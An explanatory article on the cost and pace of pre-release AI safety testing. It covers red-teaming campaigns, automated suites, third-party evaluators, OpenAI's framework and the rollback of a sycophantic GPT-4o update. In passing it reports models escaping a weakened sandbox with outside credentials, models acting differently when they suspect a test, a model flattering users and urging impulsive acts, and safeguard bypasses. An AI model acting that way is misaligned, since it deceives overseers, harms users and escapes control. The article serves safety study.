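# The cost of safety-testing each new AI model as releases come faster

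## What is tested before a model is released, and what it costs

A safety evaluation is a structured test of whether an AI model can do, or tends to do, something dangerous, such as help with a biological weapon or break into a computer without permission. The companies that build the most capable models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, run many such tests on each new model before they sell it. These are large language models, which learn to predict the next word from vast amounts of text and now also write software, operate other programs and work through long tasks alone. Because nobody specifies a model's abilities in advance, developers discover them by trying the model after training, and their findings about one version are an imperfect guide to the next.

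Pre-release safety testing of AI models is a young practice. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, was among the first third-party evaluators, which test models developed by other organisations. Beth Barnes founded it in 2022 after leaving OpenAI, and it had 20 employees in March 2024. By then governments and companies were making large plans for safety tests, but METR's policy director, Chris Painter, told TIME, "The evals are not ready." Anthropic has since warned investors, in its October 2026 share-sale filing, that AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", as quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Such filings list nearly everything that might go wrong, so the warning doesn't prove that testing has fallen behind.

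### From training to release

Developers train a model in two broad stages. Pretraining gives it general ability, and post-training turns it into an assistant that behaves as the developer wants. During training, the developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints. Testing checkpoints lets the developer fix faults before training ends, but a checkpoint may differ from the model that customers get. For instance, METR tested an early version of the model behind Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. That version was stronger at AI research than the released one, according to a passage quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi.

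A variant is a version of a model that differs in size, settings, safeguards or later training. A single model can have several variants. For example, Anthropic releases the same weights (the numbers that training produces) under two names. Claude Fable 5.1, which is available to everyone, blocks high-risk tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of those blocks for vetted organisations. During training there is also a "helpful-only" version without any safeguards, which testers want because refusals would hide what the model can do. In its *System Card* (2026) for the pair, Anthropic notes which version it used for which test.

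A developer's own staff use a new model before any customer does, so some checks come early. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a review before internal deployment, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a chapter on internal use. Outside testers typically start later, close to the launch. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, gives the dates of one such test in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It got access to OpenAI's model on 26 October 2026, sent preliminary findings on 30 October, received updated launch candidates on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

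SecureBio tested several variants of a single checkpoint. One ran without the classifiers, which are separate programs that watch for dangerous biology. Another lacked both the classifiers and the refusals trained into the model, and others had the full production safeguards. An early variant with the classifiers off rarely refused requests on a test about evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant, which SecureBio also had to test. It refused every request. Testing only the finished product would have missed the weakness, because the variants with production safeguards had refused all along.

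The developer publishes the tests and their results in a system card, released with the model. The card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has more than 200 pages. The developer also uses the results to decide whether to release the model, though they seldom settle the question. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 could help someone with basic technical training to make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. Readers of the Mythos 5.2 card cannot tell what higher score would have crossed the threshold, thezvi complains.

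Developers sometimes decide not to release a model, but they still pay for testing it. In late September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization", and customers waited nearly two months for its replacement, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

### The recurring tests and what they use up

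Testing takes money, computing power, expert time and calendar time. Developers can easily buy more computing power, but expert time is harder to buy, and spending more does little to shorten the schedule.

Automated test suites do most of the testing. A program gives the model a fixed set of prompts or tasks, and a second program, often a language model, grades the output. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes suites for jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model past its safeguards), prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in material the model reads), health advice, and factual errors. The main expense of running suites is computing power. A quiz question requires one answer, but a test of an agent requires a rollout, which is one complete attempt at a task, often with many steps and tool calls, so it costs much more.

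Once a test suite exists, the developer can run it on successive models and compare the results. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment), and most could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The grader is often the weak point of a suite. An automated judge may pass an answer because it contains a warning, even when harmful information follows, according to a Business Standard overview of current practice. People therefore have to check the automated judges.

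In red-teaming, people or programs deliberately try to make a model misbehave, in order to find its faults before others do. Expert red-teaming uses specialists, such as biologists or security engineers, who try role-play, misleading instructions and repeating the same question. Google DeepMind uses such teams alongside its automated tests. The main expense is the experts' time, and few people can judge whether a laboratory protocol would work.

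A human uplift study is an experiment that compares how well people do a task with and without a model's help. It takes both expert hours and calendar days. The Mythos 5.2 card describes a lighter exercise in which experts worked with the model on two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. Each scenario had 16 participants with a limit of 16 hours, which makes up to 512 participant-hours before grading. Graders estimated that reproducing the bacteriophage submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5, so Anthropic has run this kind of exercise more than once. The figures, which thezvi reproduces, rest on the judgement of graders and participants. A comparison group doing the same task unaided would give firmer evidence but roughly double the hours.

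Third-party testers, who do not work for the developer, supplement the developer's own tests. The UK AI Security Institute (a government body), Frontier Design and METR all tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release, and the institute and the evaluator Apollo Research contributed to the GPT-6 Astra card. Anthropic ran most of the tests of Fable 5.1 in-house, though outsiders' findings informed its decision to launch. Outside testers spend much of their time on elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability. In its early work, METR did this by searching for the best prompts, giving the model useful tools and training it further on the skills in question. Too little elicitation makes a model look safer than it is, which is one reason outside testers complained in 2026 about how few days they had.

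An alignment audit, which can use all four resources at once, investigates whether a model has hidden goals or behaves deceptively. Auditors question the model, observe it at work or examine its internals. Examining the internals relies on interpretability, a set of methods for working out what a model computes from its internal activity rather than its answers. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic combined an automated audit of behaviour with a review of the training data and an analysis of the internals. One reason for such audits is that a model may behave differently when it detects a test. Suspicions of being tested appeared in the outputs of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 more often than in those of any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. It therefore also relies on other evidence, including monitoring during training,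 transcripts of internal use and interpretability.

### Fixed and recurring cost

A developer pays some of these costs once and others with each model. Building a test is a fixed cost: someone writes the tasks, sets up the sandbox and decides what counts as a dangerous answer. Running it is a recurring cost. A simple formula keeps them apart:

*yearly cost = F + N(v·a + s·e)*

Here *F* is the cost of building the tests, *N* is the number of releases a year, and *v* is the number of variants per release. Running the automated suite on one variant costs *a*. A fresh expert campaign (red-teaming, an uplift study, outside testers) costs *e*, and *s* is the share of releases that get one.

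This example uses invented units and describes no real company: *F* = 10, *v* = 3, *a* = 0.5 and *e* = 4. The automated tests cost 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 per release, and a release with an expert campaign costs 1.5 + 4 = 5.5 on top of the fixed 10.

| Releases a year (*N*) | Share with a fresh expert campaign (*s*) | Yearly cost | Average per release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 21 | 10.5 |
| 8 | 1 | 54 | 6.75 |
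| 8 | 0.25 | 30 | 3.75 |

Going from two releases to eight raises the yearly bill from 21 to 54 but lowers the average from 10.5 to 6.75. Dividing the formula by *N* gives an average of *F/N* + *v·a* + *s·e*, and a larger *N* shrinks only the first term. Shipping new models or updates more often therefore cannot by itself make each one more expensive to test. If the cost per model is rising, then the suite or the expert campaign has become more expensive, there are more variants to cover, or the tests stop being useful and the developer has to pay *F* again. If every release needed a newly built suite, eight releases would cost 8 × (10 + 1.5 + 4) = 124 in the same invented units, or 15.5 each, and releasing more often would no longer lower the average.

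Tests can become less useful over time. A test is saturated when models score so high that it no longer separates safe models from dangerous ones or weak models from strong ones. On a test of running influence campaigns, the helpful-only variant of Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that Anthropic associates with a higher tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the test appeared saturated and partly because its targets were simulated people, so the company had paid for a run and still lacked an answer. Tests also become less useful when their questions leak into training data, because a model can then score well by recognising them, and the developer needs new ones.

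There are also reasons to expect *a*, the cost per model, to rise, though they don't show by how much. In a November 2026 paper, Anthropic argued that single prompts miss harm that builds up over a conversation, and it recommended simulations in which one model plays the user and reacts to each answer. One example from the paper, reported by Business Standard, is a romance scam that a user presents, step by step, as help for a widowed relative. A ten-turn conversation needs at least ten answers from the model under test, plus the simulated user's messages, while a single-prompt test needs one answer.

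In the last row of the table, only a quarter of releases get a fresh expert campaign, and testing eight models costs 30, not much more than testing two did before. The other six rely on evidence reuse, which means using an earlier model's test results to judge a new model instead of repeating the tests. Whether this is sensible depends on how similar the models are, which the formula doesn't account for.

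### How fast releases come

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and in July 2026 it examined how long each top-scoring model had kept its lead. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. OpenAI's o1 had the next-longest lead, at a little over three months. From February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, to June 2026, the leader changed 17 times and the median lead lasted about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

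This is a rough measure of how often models are released. It pools every developer, so closer competition would shorten the leads even if no company released anything sooner, and it omits models that set no record. Each company pays for its own testing, so its release dates are a better guide. Anthropic's past year of releases runs from the model announced in *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* (2025) to those announced in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The dates in between come from Epoch AI's table, the system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) and *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5* (2026), and, for Haiku, CNA's *Anthropic unveils new Fable, Mythos models as competition heats up*.

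| Release | Claude model |
|---|---|
| 24 November 2025 | Opus 4.5 |
| 5 February 2026 | Opus 4.6 |
| 17 February 2026 | Sonnet 4.6 |
| 16 April 2026 | Opus 4.7 |
| 28 May 2026 | Opus 4.8 |
| 9 June 2026 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 30 June 2026 | Sonnet 5 |
| 1 September 2026 | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 |
| October 2026 | Haiku 5.5 |
| 9 November 2026 | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |

Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 also appeared between July and early November. That makes at least 13 launches in 50 weeks, counting each Fable and Mythos pair once. Epoch AI lists five launch dates for the company in the twelve months before Opus 4.5.

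Thirteen launches need not mean thirteen full rounds of testing. Anthropic tested the one model underlying Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and OpenAI covered GPT-6.2 Astra and its sibling GPT-6.2 Sol in a single card. But developers also test lesser releases. The table of contents in Anthropic's card for the mid-size Sonnet 5 lists sections on catastrophic risk and external testing. When OpenAI updated two existing models in October 2026, it published another list of tests, from jailbreaks to deception, in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026).

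Faster releases put the most strain on testing time, because the number of days needed for each model doesn't fall as more models are tested. SecureBio began its work on GPT-6.2 Astra 22 days before the release. An outside team with the same lead time would have started testing Fable 5 on 18 May, ten days before Opus 4.8 went on sale, and Sonnet 5 the day before Fable 5 came out.

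## From GPT-4 to o3: expert red-teaming in less time

OpenAI spent about six months on safety work before it released GPT-4 in March 2023. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testers were getting only days with the company's newest models. Much of the public record on the time and cost of expert red-teaming concerns these models and GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in between. The experts' fees were small. Each GPT-4 expert's working hours would fit into a single week, and the rest of the process took up most of the six months.

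### How an expert campaign runs

OpenAI has brought in outside red-teamers since 2022, when it was preparing its image generator DALL-E 2. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure. Staff first decide which dangers to look for, using early test results, past problems and how they expect people to use the model. For each danger, they try to state who might harm whom and how, then recruit specialists accordingly. For GPT-4, the company prioritized natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act on its own, while for DALL-E 3 it was more concerned with misleading images and bias.

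Staff then choose which version of the model the experts will test. Testing an early checkpoint without safeguards reveals dangerous abilities while there is still time to act on them, but it is harder to use, may need its own engineering support, and may have faults that disappear before release. A nearly finished version is closer to what customers will get but leaves less time for changes. Long campaigns therefore go through several checkpoints.

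The experts receive instructions and an interface, then probe the model. For each finding, they typically record the prompt, the model's output, the type of harm, a severity rating and the reason for the rating. OpenAI's staff then decide whether each output breaks an existing policy. If no policy covers it, they have to write one or change their definition of how the model should behave, which Ahmad and colleagues call a key challenge. Engineers can then retrain the model or add a filter, and the experts test the new version.

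Staff can also turn the experts' findings into automated tests. For DALL-E 3, they took prompts from the red-teamers, had GPT-4 write similar ones, and used a GPT-4 classifier to check that the system refused or rewrote the harmful ones. Reusing such tests replaces part of the experts' recurring fee with a fixed cost.

GPT-4 went through this cycle several times. Its training ended in August 2022, and OpenAI began recruiting experts that month, according to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). More than 50 took part, from fields including chemistry, biological and nuclear risks, cybersecurity, disinformation, fairness, economics, law, education and healthcare. They tested early versions of the model and later ones with unfinished safeguards, and OpenAI added more safeguards between rounds. Paul Röttger, who studied online hate speech at Oxford, reported harmful outputs, waited for OpenAI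 to deal with them and then tried again, according to Sifted. Murgia (2023) reported in *OpenAI's red team*, for the Financial Times, that security testers found the model's answers became considerably safer over the months.

OpenAI spent the six months on safety research, risk assessment and repairs as well as testing. It said it took this long partly because it feared a race between developers that could lower safety standards. It hired forecasters, who predicted that waiting another six months would ease the race further. The campaign still had gaps. Most of the experts had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and Aviv Ovadya, a Harvard researcher on the team, later argued that testing needed to go further, according to Marketplace's *GPT-4 needs more robust testing, “red team” member says*.

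GPT-4o needed a larger team because it could hear and speak as well as read and write. OpenAI worked with more than 100 red-teamers, who spoke 45 languages and came from 29 countries, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024). They worked from early March to late June 2024, in four phases:

| Phase | Red-teamers | Version tested | Kind of testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Early checkpoints, still in development | Single exchanges in text and audio |
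| 2 | 30 | Checkpoints with early safeguards | Single exchanges and longer conversations, now with images as input |
| 3 | 65 | Later checkpoints and release candidates with improved safeguards | Longer conversations, with images as output too |
| 4 | 65 | Final candidates | Spoken conversations in real time, in the iPhone app |

The phases had 170 places in total, so some people probably took part in more than one. OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May, about two and a half months into the campaign, although the voice mode that the last group tested reached users later. Red-teaming of the version for software developers was still under way in August.

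During testing, GPT-4o occasionally imitated the user's voice. A test written for a text model would have missed this. In response, OpenAI restricted the model to a few preset voices and added a classifier that cuts off any other voice. The classifier caught every meaningful deviation in the company's own tests. OpenAI also converted older test questions from text to speech instead of writing new ones, but computer-generated speech lacks the background noise and interruptions of real conversations.

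### The Financial Times report and OpenAI's reply

The Financial Times published its report on 11 April 2025, shortly before OpenAI released o3, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. Eight people familiar with the matter said that staff and outside groups had recently had "just days" to assess new models, with fewer resources than before, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). One person testing o3 told the newspaper, "We had more thorough safety testing when [the technology] was less important," as quoted in Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*. Another source said that testers had discovered some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities only after two months of testing.

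A former member of OpenAI's technical staff called it bad practice to test one checkpoint of a model and release another. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, was concerned about fine-tuning tests, in which testers train a finished model further on selected material to find out how much a customised version could help a determined criminal. OpenAI had committed to such tests, and Adler said that the public deserved to know if it wasn't carrying them out. According to the newspaper, OpenAI had done so only for older, less capable models. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* notes that the safety report for o3-mini, a smaller model from the same family as o3, mentions a fine-tuning result for GPT-4o but none for newer models.

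Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are", as quoted in Outsource Accelerator's *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*. OpenAI said that automation had made its testing more efficient and that it still tested its models thoroughly for catastrophic risks. It said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the released models. It also said that no agreed standard required tests involving fine-tuning and that it documented its methods openly.

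The eight sources are good evidence that many testers had less time than before, and OpenAI did not deny it. But comparing six months with a few days exaggerates the change. The six months for GPT-4 included research and repairs, and no expert tested full-time for that whole period, while "days" refers to the time testers had with a model.

OpenAI's own account, the *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (April 2025), supports parts of both versions. The outside evaluator METR worked on the models for 15 days, which is more than a week but far less than six months. METR tested earlier checkpoints, as the critics had complained, but outside evaluators as a group also received the final launch candidates.

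For tests with images, OpenAI gave its red-teamers an interface that showed answers from GPT-4o, o1 and near-final checkpoints of o3 and o4-mini side by side, without naming the models. The red-teamers then picked the least safe answer. This design uses experts' time efficiently, because each session compares four models. But OpenAI gave the experts several checkpoints of o3 and o4-mini and pooled the results, so we can't tell from them whether the last checkpoint was safer or more dangerous than earlier ones.

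This problem predates o3. OpenAI's own staff red-teamed the launch version of GPT-4 on 10 March 2023, only days before its release, while the outside experts had worked on earlier versions. How much this matters depends on how much the model changes after the experts finish. OpenAI's assurance that the checkpoints were nearly identical may well be true, but outsiders would need test results for both versions to confirm it.

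Automation explains less of the drop in testing time than OpenAI's reply suggests. The company already had automated tests in 2022, built to speed up comparisons between checkpoints of GPT-4, and testing still took six months. Automated tests based on old findings also become saturated. One suite for o3 consisted of jailbreaks that human red-teamers had collected earlier. On a scale where 1 means no unsafe answers, o1 scored 0.97 and o3 scored 1. The result shows that o3 resisted those attacks, but it doesn't help testers find new ones. Five months before the report, Ahmad and colleagues had written that human testers are most useful where no reliable benchmark exists yet.

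The claim about GPT-4's late discovery is weaker evidence. It comes from one unnamed person, and the accounts don't identify the danger. The testers may have needed two months of practice with the model, or the right specialist may have started late and found the problem on the first day. In the second case, better planning could have saved the two months. The critics' claim about fine-tuning is stronger, because anyone can check which results OpenAI published. OpenAI may have run the tests without publishing the results, but when it answered the critics, it defended its methods and supplied no results.

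A long red-teaming campaign can still leave too little time for some tests. GPT-4o had nearly four months of external red-teaming, but a source quoted by Windows Central said that OpenAI had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to release, and that "we basically failed at the process."

### What the experts cost

OpenAI has published no budget for red-teaming GPT-4, GPT-4o or o3. Ahmad and colleagues call external red-teaming "resource intensive" in time and money and warn that smaller organisations may be unable to do it at scale, but they give no cost figures.

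The best figures on cost come from Murgia's interviews with more than a dozen members of the GPT-4 team. Each expert spent 10 to 40 hours testing the model, and most of those interviewed received about $100 an hour. If 50 people worked those hours at that rate, the testing took 500 to 2,000 hours and cost $50,000 to $200,000 in fees. This rough estimate leaves out the salaries of the staff who recruited the experts, read their reports and repaired the model, as well as the computing power and the income that OpenAI gave up by waiting.

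Even if the true fees were several times higher, they would be trivial for a company that raised $40 billion in a single funding round in 2025. OpenAI therefore had little reason to shorten its campaigns to save money on experts. Delaying a release costs more, which fits what the Financial Times's sources said, that OpenAI wanted to release its models sooner because of competition.

Current rates are harder to find. At the GPT-4 rate, the expert exercise for Claude Mythos 5.2, with up to 512 participant-hours, would have cost up to about $51,000, but Anthropic may have paid more or less. Some companies now sell red-teaming as a service. Leonard Tang, who runs one of them, Haize Labs, told Sherwood News that OpenAI had paid the company for work that included red-teaming GPT-4o, but the article doesn't include a price.

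With a bug bounty, the company pays for results instead of hours. In April 2023, a month after releasing GPT-4, OpenAI announced a programme that paid outsiders a set amount for each vulnerability they reported (Pringle, 2023). The top payment was $20,000, which would have bought 200 hours of expert time at the GPT-4 rate. Bounties are cheap because participants who find nothing get nothing. For the same reason, an unclaimed bounty is weak evidence of safety unless the company knows how many people tried and for how long. Bounties also cannot replace a planned campaign, because participants choose what to look for.

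Expert red-teaming probably costs more per model as models improve. According to Ahmad and colleagues, fewer people know enough to judge whether a model's answers are dangerous as those answers become more sophisticated, and testers have to work longer to get past stronger safeguards. New abilities also widen the search. For example, the number of experts grew from about 50 for GPT-4 to more than 100 for GPT-4o.

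### What a shorter window leaves out

Much of a red-teaming campaign can run in parallel. A chemist and a lawyer can test the same checkpoint on the same day while automated suites run on another copy. Staff can recruit the experts and build the interface before training ends. If all the GPT-4 experts had been free at the same time, they could each have completed their 10 to 40 hours within one working week. A company can therefore save a good deal of time by preparing early and hiring more people.

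Finding a fault, fixing it and testing the fix have to happen in that order. In SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, one such round took 18 days from access to final report, including a week's wait for updated launch candidates. More testers might have shortened the testing, but OpenAI would still have had to prepare the updated candidates.

At that pace, six months would allow about ten rounds, and the 15 days METR had for o3 would not quite allow one. Real campaigns are less regular, and some repairs take only an afternoon. Still, if testers get a model less than a week before release and find a serious fault, the developer has to postpone the launch, release the model with the fault, or add a quick filter that may not be tested until customers use it.

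A short window also rules out some tests. Fine-tuning tests require custom datasets, further training and outside experts, so testers can't set them up in a few days. The short window limits which experts can take part, too. The GPT-4 team consisted of academics, lawyers, teachers and security researchers, most of whom had other jobs. Someone who can spare 40 hours over several months may not be able to spare them all next week, and people with rarer expertise are harder to replace.

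Developers can do some of the testing after release. Heather Frase of Georgetown University, who tested whether GPT-4 could assist with crimes, told Murgia that testing has to continue once a model is in use, because systems behave differently in the real world. Testers can try the complete product, including the monitoring of accounts, only at that stage. Finding a fault late may be acceptable if the fault is a biased tone, but much less so if the model helps with weapons, since some users may already have received that help.

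Developers can also save experts' time for new problems by automatically repeating old tests, a practice known as regression testing. OpenAI did this for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship of September 2026, by rerunning jailbreaks from earlier testing periods. It also added new rounds of automated red-teaming and continued red-teaming by people inside and outside the company. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI reports that the model refused 91.5% of the requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Unlike o3, which had a perfect score, Astra still had failures to investigate.

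Published testing durations since o3 vary widely. Some come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which the blogger miclchen compiled from system cards with the help of an AI model, checking only a sample. For GPT-5, in August 2025, Microsoft's red team had more than 70 experts test multiple checkpoints over several weeks. Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI, so the test was hardly independent, but it shows that after the Financial Times report, OpenAI did not limit every campaign to a few days. In November 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had one week with Claude Opus 4.5, including at least two or three days of red-teaming.

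SecureBio's specialists tested two checkpoints of GPT-5.5, an April 2026 flagship, in eight days, from 2 to 9 April. That is long enough to compare two versions, but leaves little time to fix a fault in one and confirm the fix in the other. Half a year later, SecureBio had 18 days with GPT-6.2 Astra, which was enough time for both.

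## GPT-4o's updates and GPT-4.1: which changes count as a new model

Red-teaming the original GPT-4o took nearly four months. By early May 2025, OpenAI had made five major updates since launch to the version in ChatGPT, mainly to its personality and helpfulness. Repeating the red-teaming for each update, one after another, would have taken about a year and a half. A company that updates models this often needs a rule for deciding which changes require new tests. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew one GPT-4o update within days because the model flattered users. That month, it also released a new model, GPT-4.1, without a system card.

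### The update that flattered users

OpenAI explained the withdrawal in two post-mortems, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and the more detailed *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please users at the expense of honesty. As well as flattering users, the updated GPT-4o fuelled anger, confirmed people's doubts and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI acknowledged a risk to users' mental health.

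OpenAI's staff make such an update by taking a pretrained model and repeating the post-training. The model first learns from sample answers. Then it writes its own answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Staff test many small adjustments separately, combine them and evaluate the result. The April update added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with memory changes and fresher data. Each change had looked useful by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

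OpenAI did test the combined model before launching it:

| Check | What it covered | Outcome for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Automated evaluations | Maths, coding, chat performance, personality, usefulness | Generally good |
| Hands-on testing by OpenAI's own experts | How the model feels to use | Some testers felt the behaviour was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus questions on subjects such as suicide and health | Did not stop the launch |
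| A/B test, comparing versions with a small group of users | Ratings, preferences, patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI reserved its more expensive checks for other launches. It tested only potential frontier models, meaning the most capable ones, for catastrophic abilities. It red-teamed only those models and risky new features.

None of the checks measured sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk for some time, and company researchers were studying emotional reliance on the model, but nobody had turned that work into a test that an update had to pass. The hands-on testers weren't told to look for flattery either, and some worried more about the model's tone and style. Yet the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave, has an entire section against sycophancy, as former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler pointed out to Fortune (2025).

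The update scored well, but a few experts were uneasy about it. OpenAI launched it because users in the A/B test liked it, a decision the company later called "the wrong call". The A/B test was poor evidence against the experts' concerns because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that had probably pushed the model towards flattery in training. A model that had learned to please its raters would be expected to do well on such a test.

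The rollout started on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was obvious, and that night staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

More time with the same tests would probably not have helped. OpenAI lacked a relevant test, and building one is a fixed cost. It also overruled its experts, whose review was the only check that had picked something up. It had already paid for their hours, so acting on their warning would mainly have meant a delay.

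OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also said that hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems could now block a launch, even when the only evidence was a tester's judgement and the A/B results looked good. Volunteers would sometimes try a model before its general release. The company had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. It promised to publish known limitations with future updates. These steps make a small update slower and more expensive to launch, though OpenAI didn't estimate by how much.

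### GPT-4.1 and the missing system card

OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 on 14 April, ten days before the GPT-4o update, at first only to software developers. It came in three sizes, the smaller two called mini and nano. The largest scored 54.6% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-4.1 model family*. eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand* reports that this was 21.4 points higher than GPT-4o's score.

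An OpenAI spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", so the company would not publish a system card for it (*OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report*, 2025). OpenAI later added that the model "doesn't introduce new modalities or ways of interacting with the model" (*OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT*). Modalities are kinds of input and output, such as speech, and speech had required new tests for GPT-4o.

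AI researchers accused the company of lowering its standards of transparency. The coding score supports their criticism, because programming skill is useful to hackers and GPT-4.1 had clearly overtaken GPT-4o, which OpenAI had given to more than 100 red-teamers. But OpenAI was comparing GPT-4.1 with the best models available, not with GPT-4o. If tests show that a more capable model can't help with a weapon, a weaker one probably can't either.

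That reasoning works for abilities but not for safeguards, since a less capable model may be easier to trick. According to CyberScoop, SplxAI, a company that sells red-teaming, tested GPT-4.1 after its release and found it three times more likely than its predecessor to bypass safeguards and allow misuse. SplxAI had a commercial interest in finding faults, and the rate can still be low after a threefold increase. Still, readers expect to find this kind of result in a system card, and OpenAI had not published one for GPT-4.1.

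On 14 May 2025, OpenAI opened its Safety Evaluations Hub, a web page with its models' scores on tests for harmful content, jailbreaks and hallucinations. It planned to update the page with "major model updates", according to *OpenAI pledges to publish AI safety test results more often* (Wiggers, 2025). The page included GPT-4.1, according to Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content*. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* quotes OpenAI as saying that it also used these tests internally when deciding whether to deploy a model.

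The Hub addressed part of the criticism by showing that OpenAI had run some safety tests on GPT-4.1, but it did not show whether those tests came before the launch. OpenAI said the page held only a subset of its results. The test categories described in press reports do not include biological weapons or hacking, the dangers for which the "frontier" label matters most.

### The rule for fresh tests

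OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out when the company must test a model for catastrophic abilities. This second version is dated 15 April 2025, the day after GPT-4.1's launch, and OpenAI first applied it to o3 and o4-mini. It tracks three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each has a High threshold and a more serious Critical one. A model reaches High in biology, for example, if it gives someone with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. OpenAI must put sufficient safeguards in place before releasing a model that reaches High.

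The framework applies to any new or updated deployment with a "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold, unless OpenAI has already dealt with the resulting risks in an earlier report on its safeguards. OpenAI gives four examples:

- every frontier model that it plans to release to outsiders
- any agent, even one used only inside the company, that substantially extends what such systems can do
- a significant change in how it offers an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it
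- an incremental update or distilled model (a smaller model trained to imitate a larger one) with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability"

A footnote exempts most small changes. If OpenAI has found a model to be below the High threshold, versions it fine-tunes, distils or compresses from that model ordinarily need no further safety measures, unless there is reason to suspect a significant gain in ability. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, decides doubtful cases.

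This rule is partly circular, because an unexpected gain triggers the measurement, but staff can't know about the gain until somebody measures it. Ordinary benchmarks can hint at a gain, as the coding score did for GPT-4.1, but they may not cover the dangerous skill.

Testing has two stages. Every covered model goes through what OpenAI calls Scalable Evaluations, automated tests with preset scores that indicate the model may be near a threshold. Staff report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, which can conclude that the model has crossed a threshold, recommend no further action, or ask for the second stage, a Deep Dive, which may include expert red-teaming, laboratory studies or outside evaluators. OpenAI said it chose this design partly because it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and needed tests that could keep up.

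Suppose OpenAI changes the personality of a model that scored 45 on an automated biology suite, where 60 would be a warning (the numbers are invented). Staff first ask whether the updated model could plausibly reach High. Since they have only changed its tone, they may decide the framework doesn't apply and run no tests under it. If they do run the suite and the model scores 48, the group can recommend against further action, in which case no biologist tries the model.

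Five such updates, each adding 3 points, would raise the model's score to 60, although none of them looks significant by itself. Running the suite after every update would catch this if each score is compared with the fixed warning score and not only with the previous update's score.

Neither stage would have caught GPT-4o's sycophancy, because it isn't one of the three tracked dangers. In the same revision, OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework, saying it didn't fit the company's criteria for severe harm. OpenAI now handles persuasion through the Model Spec and its rules for users.

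### What a missed warning costs

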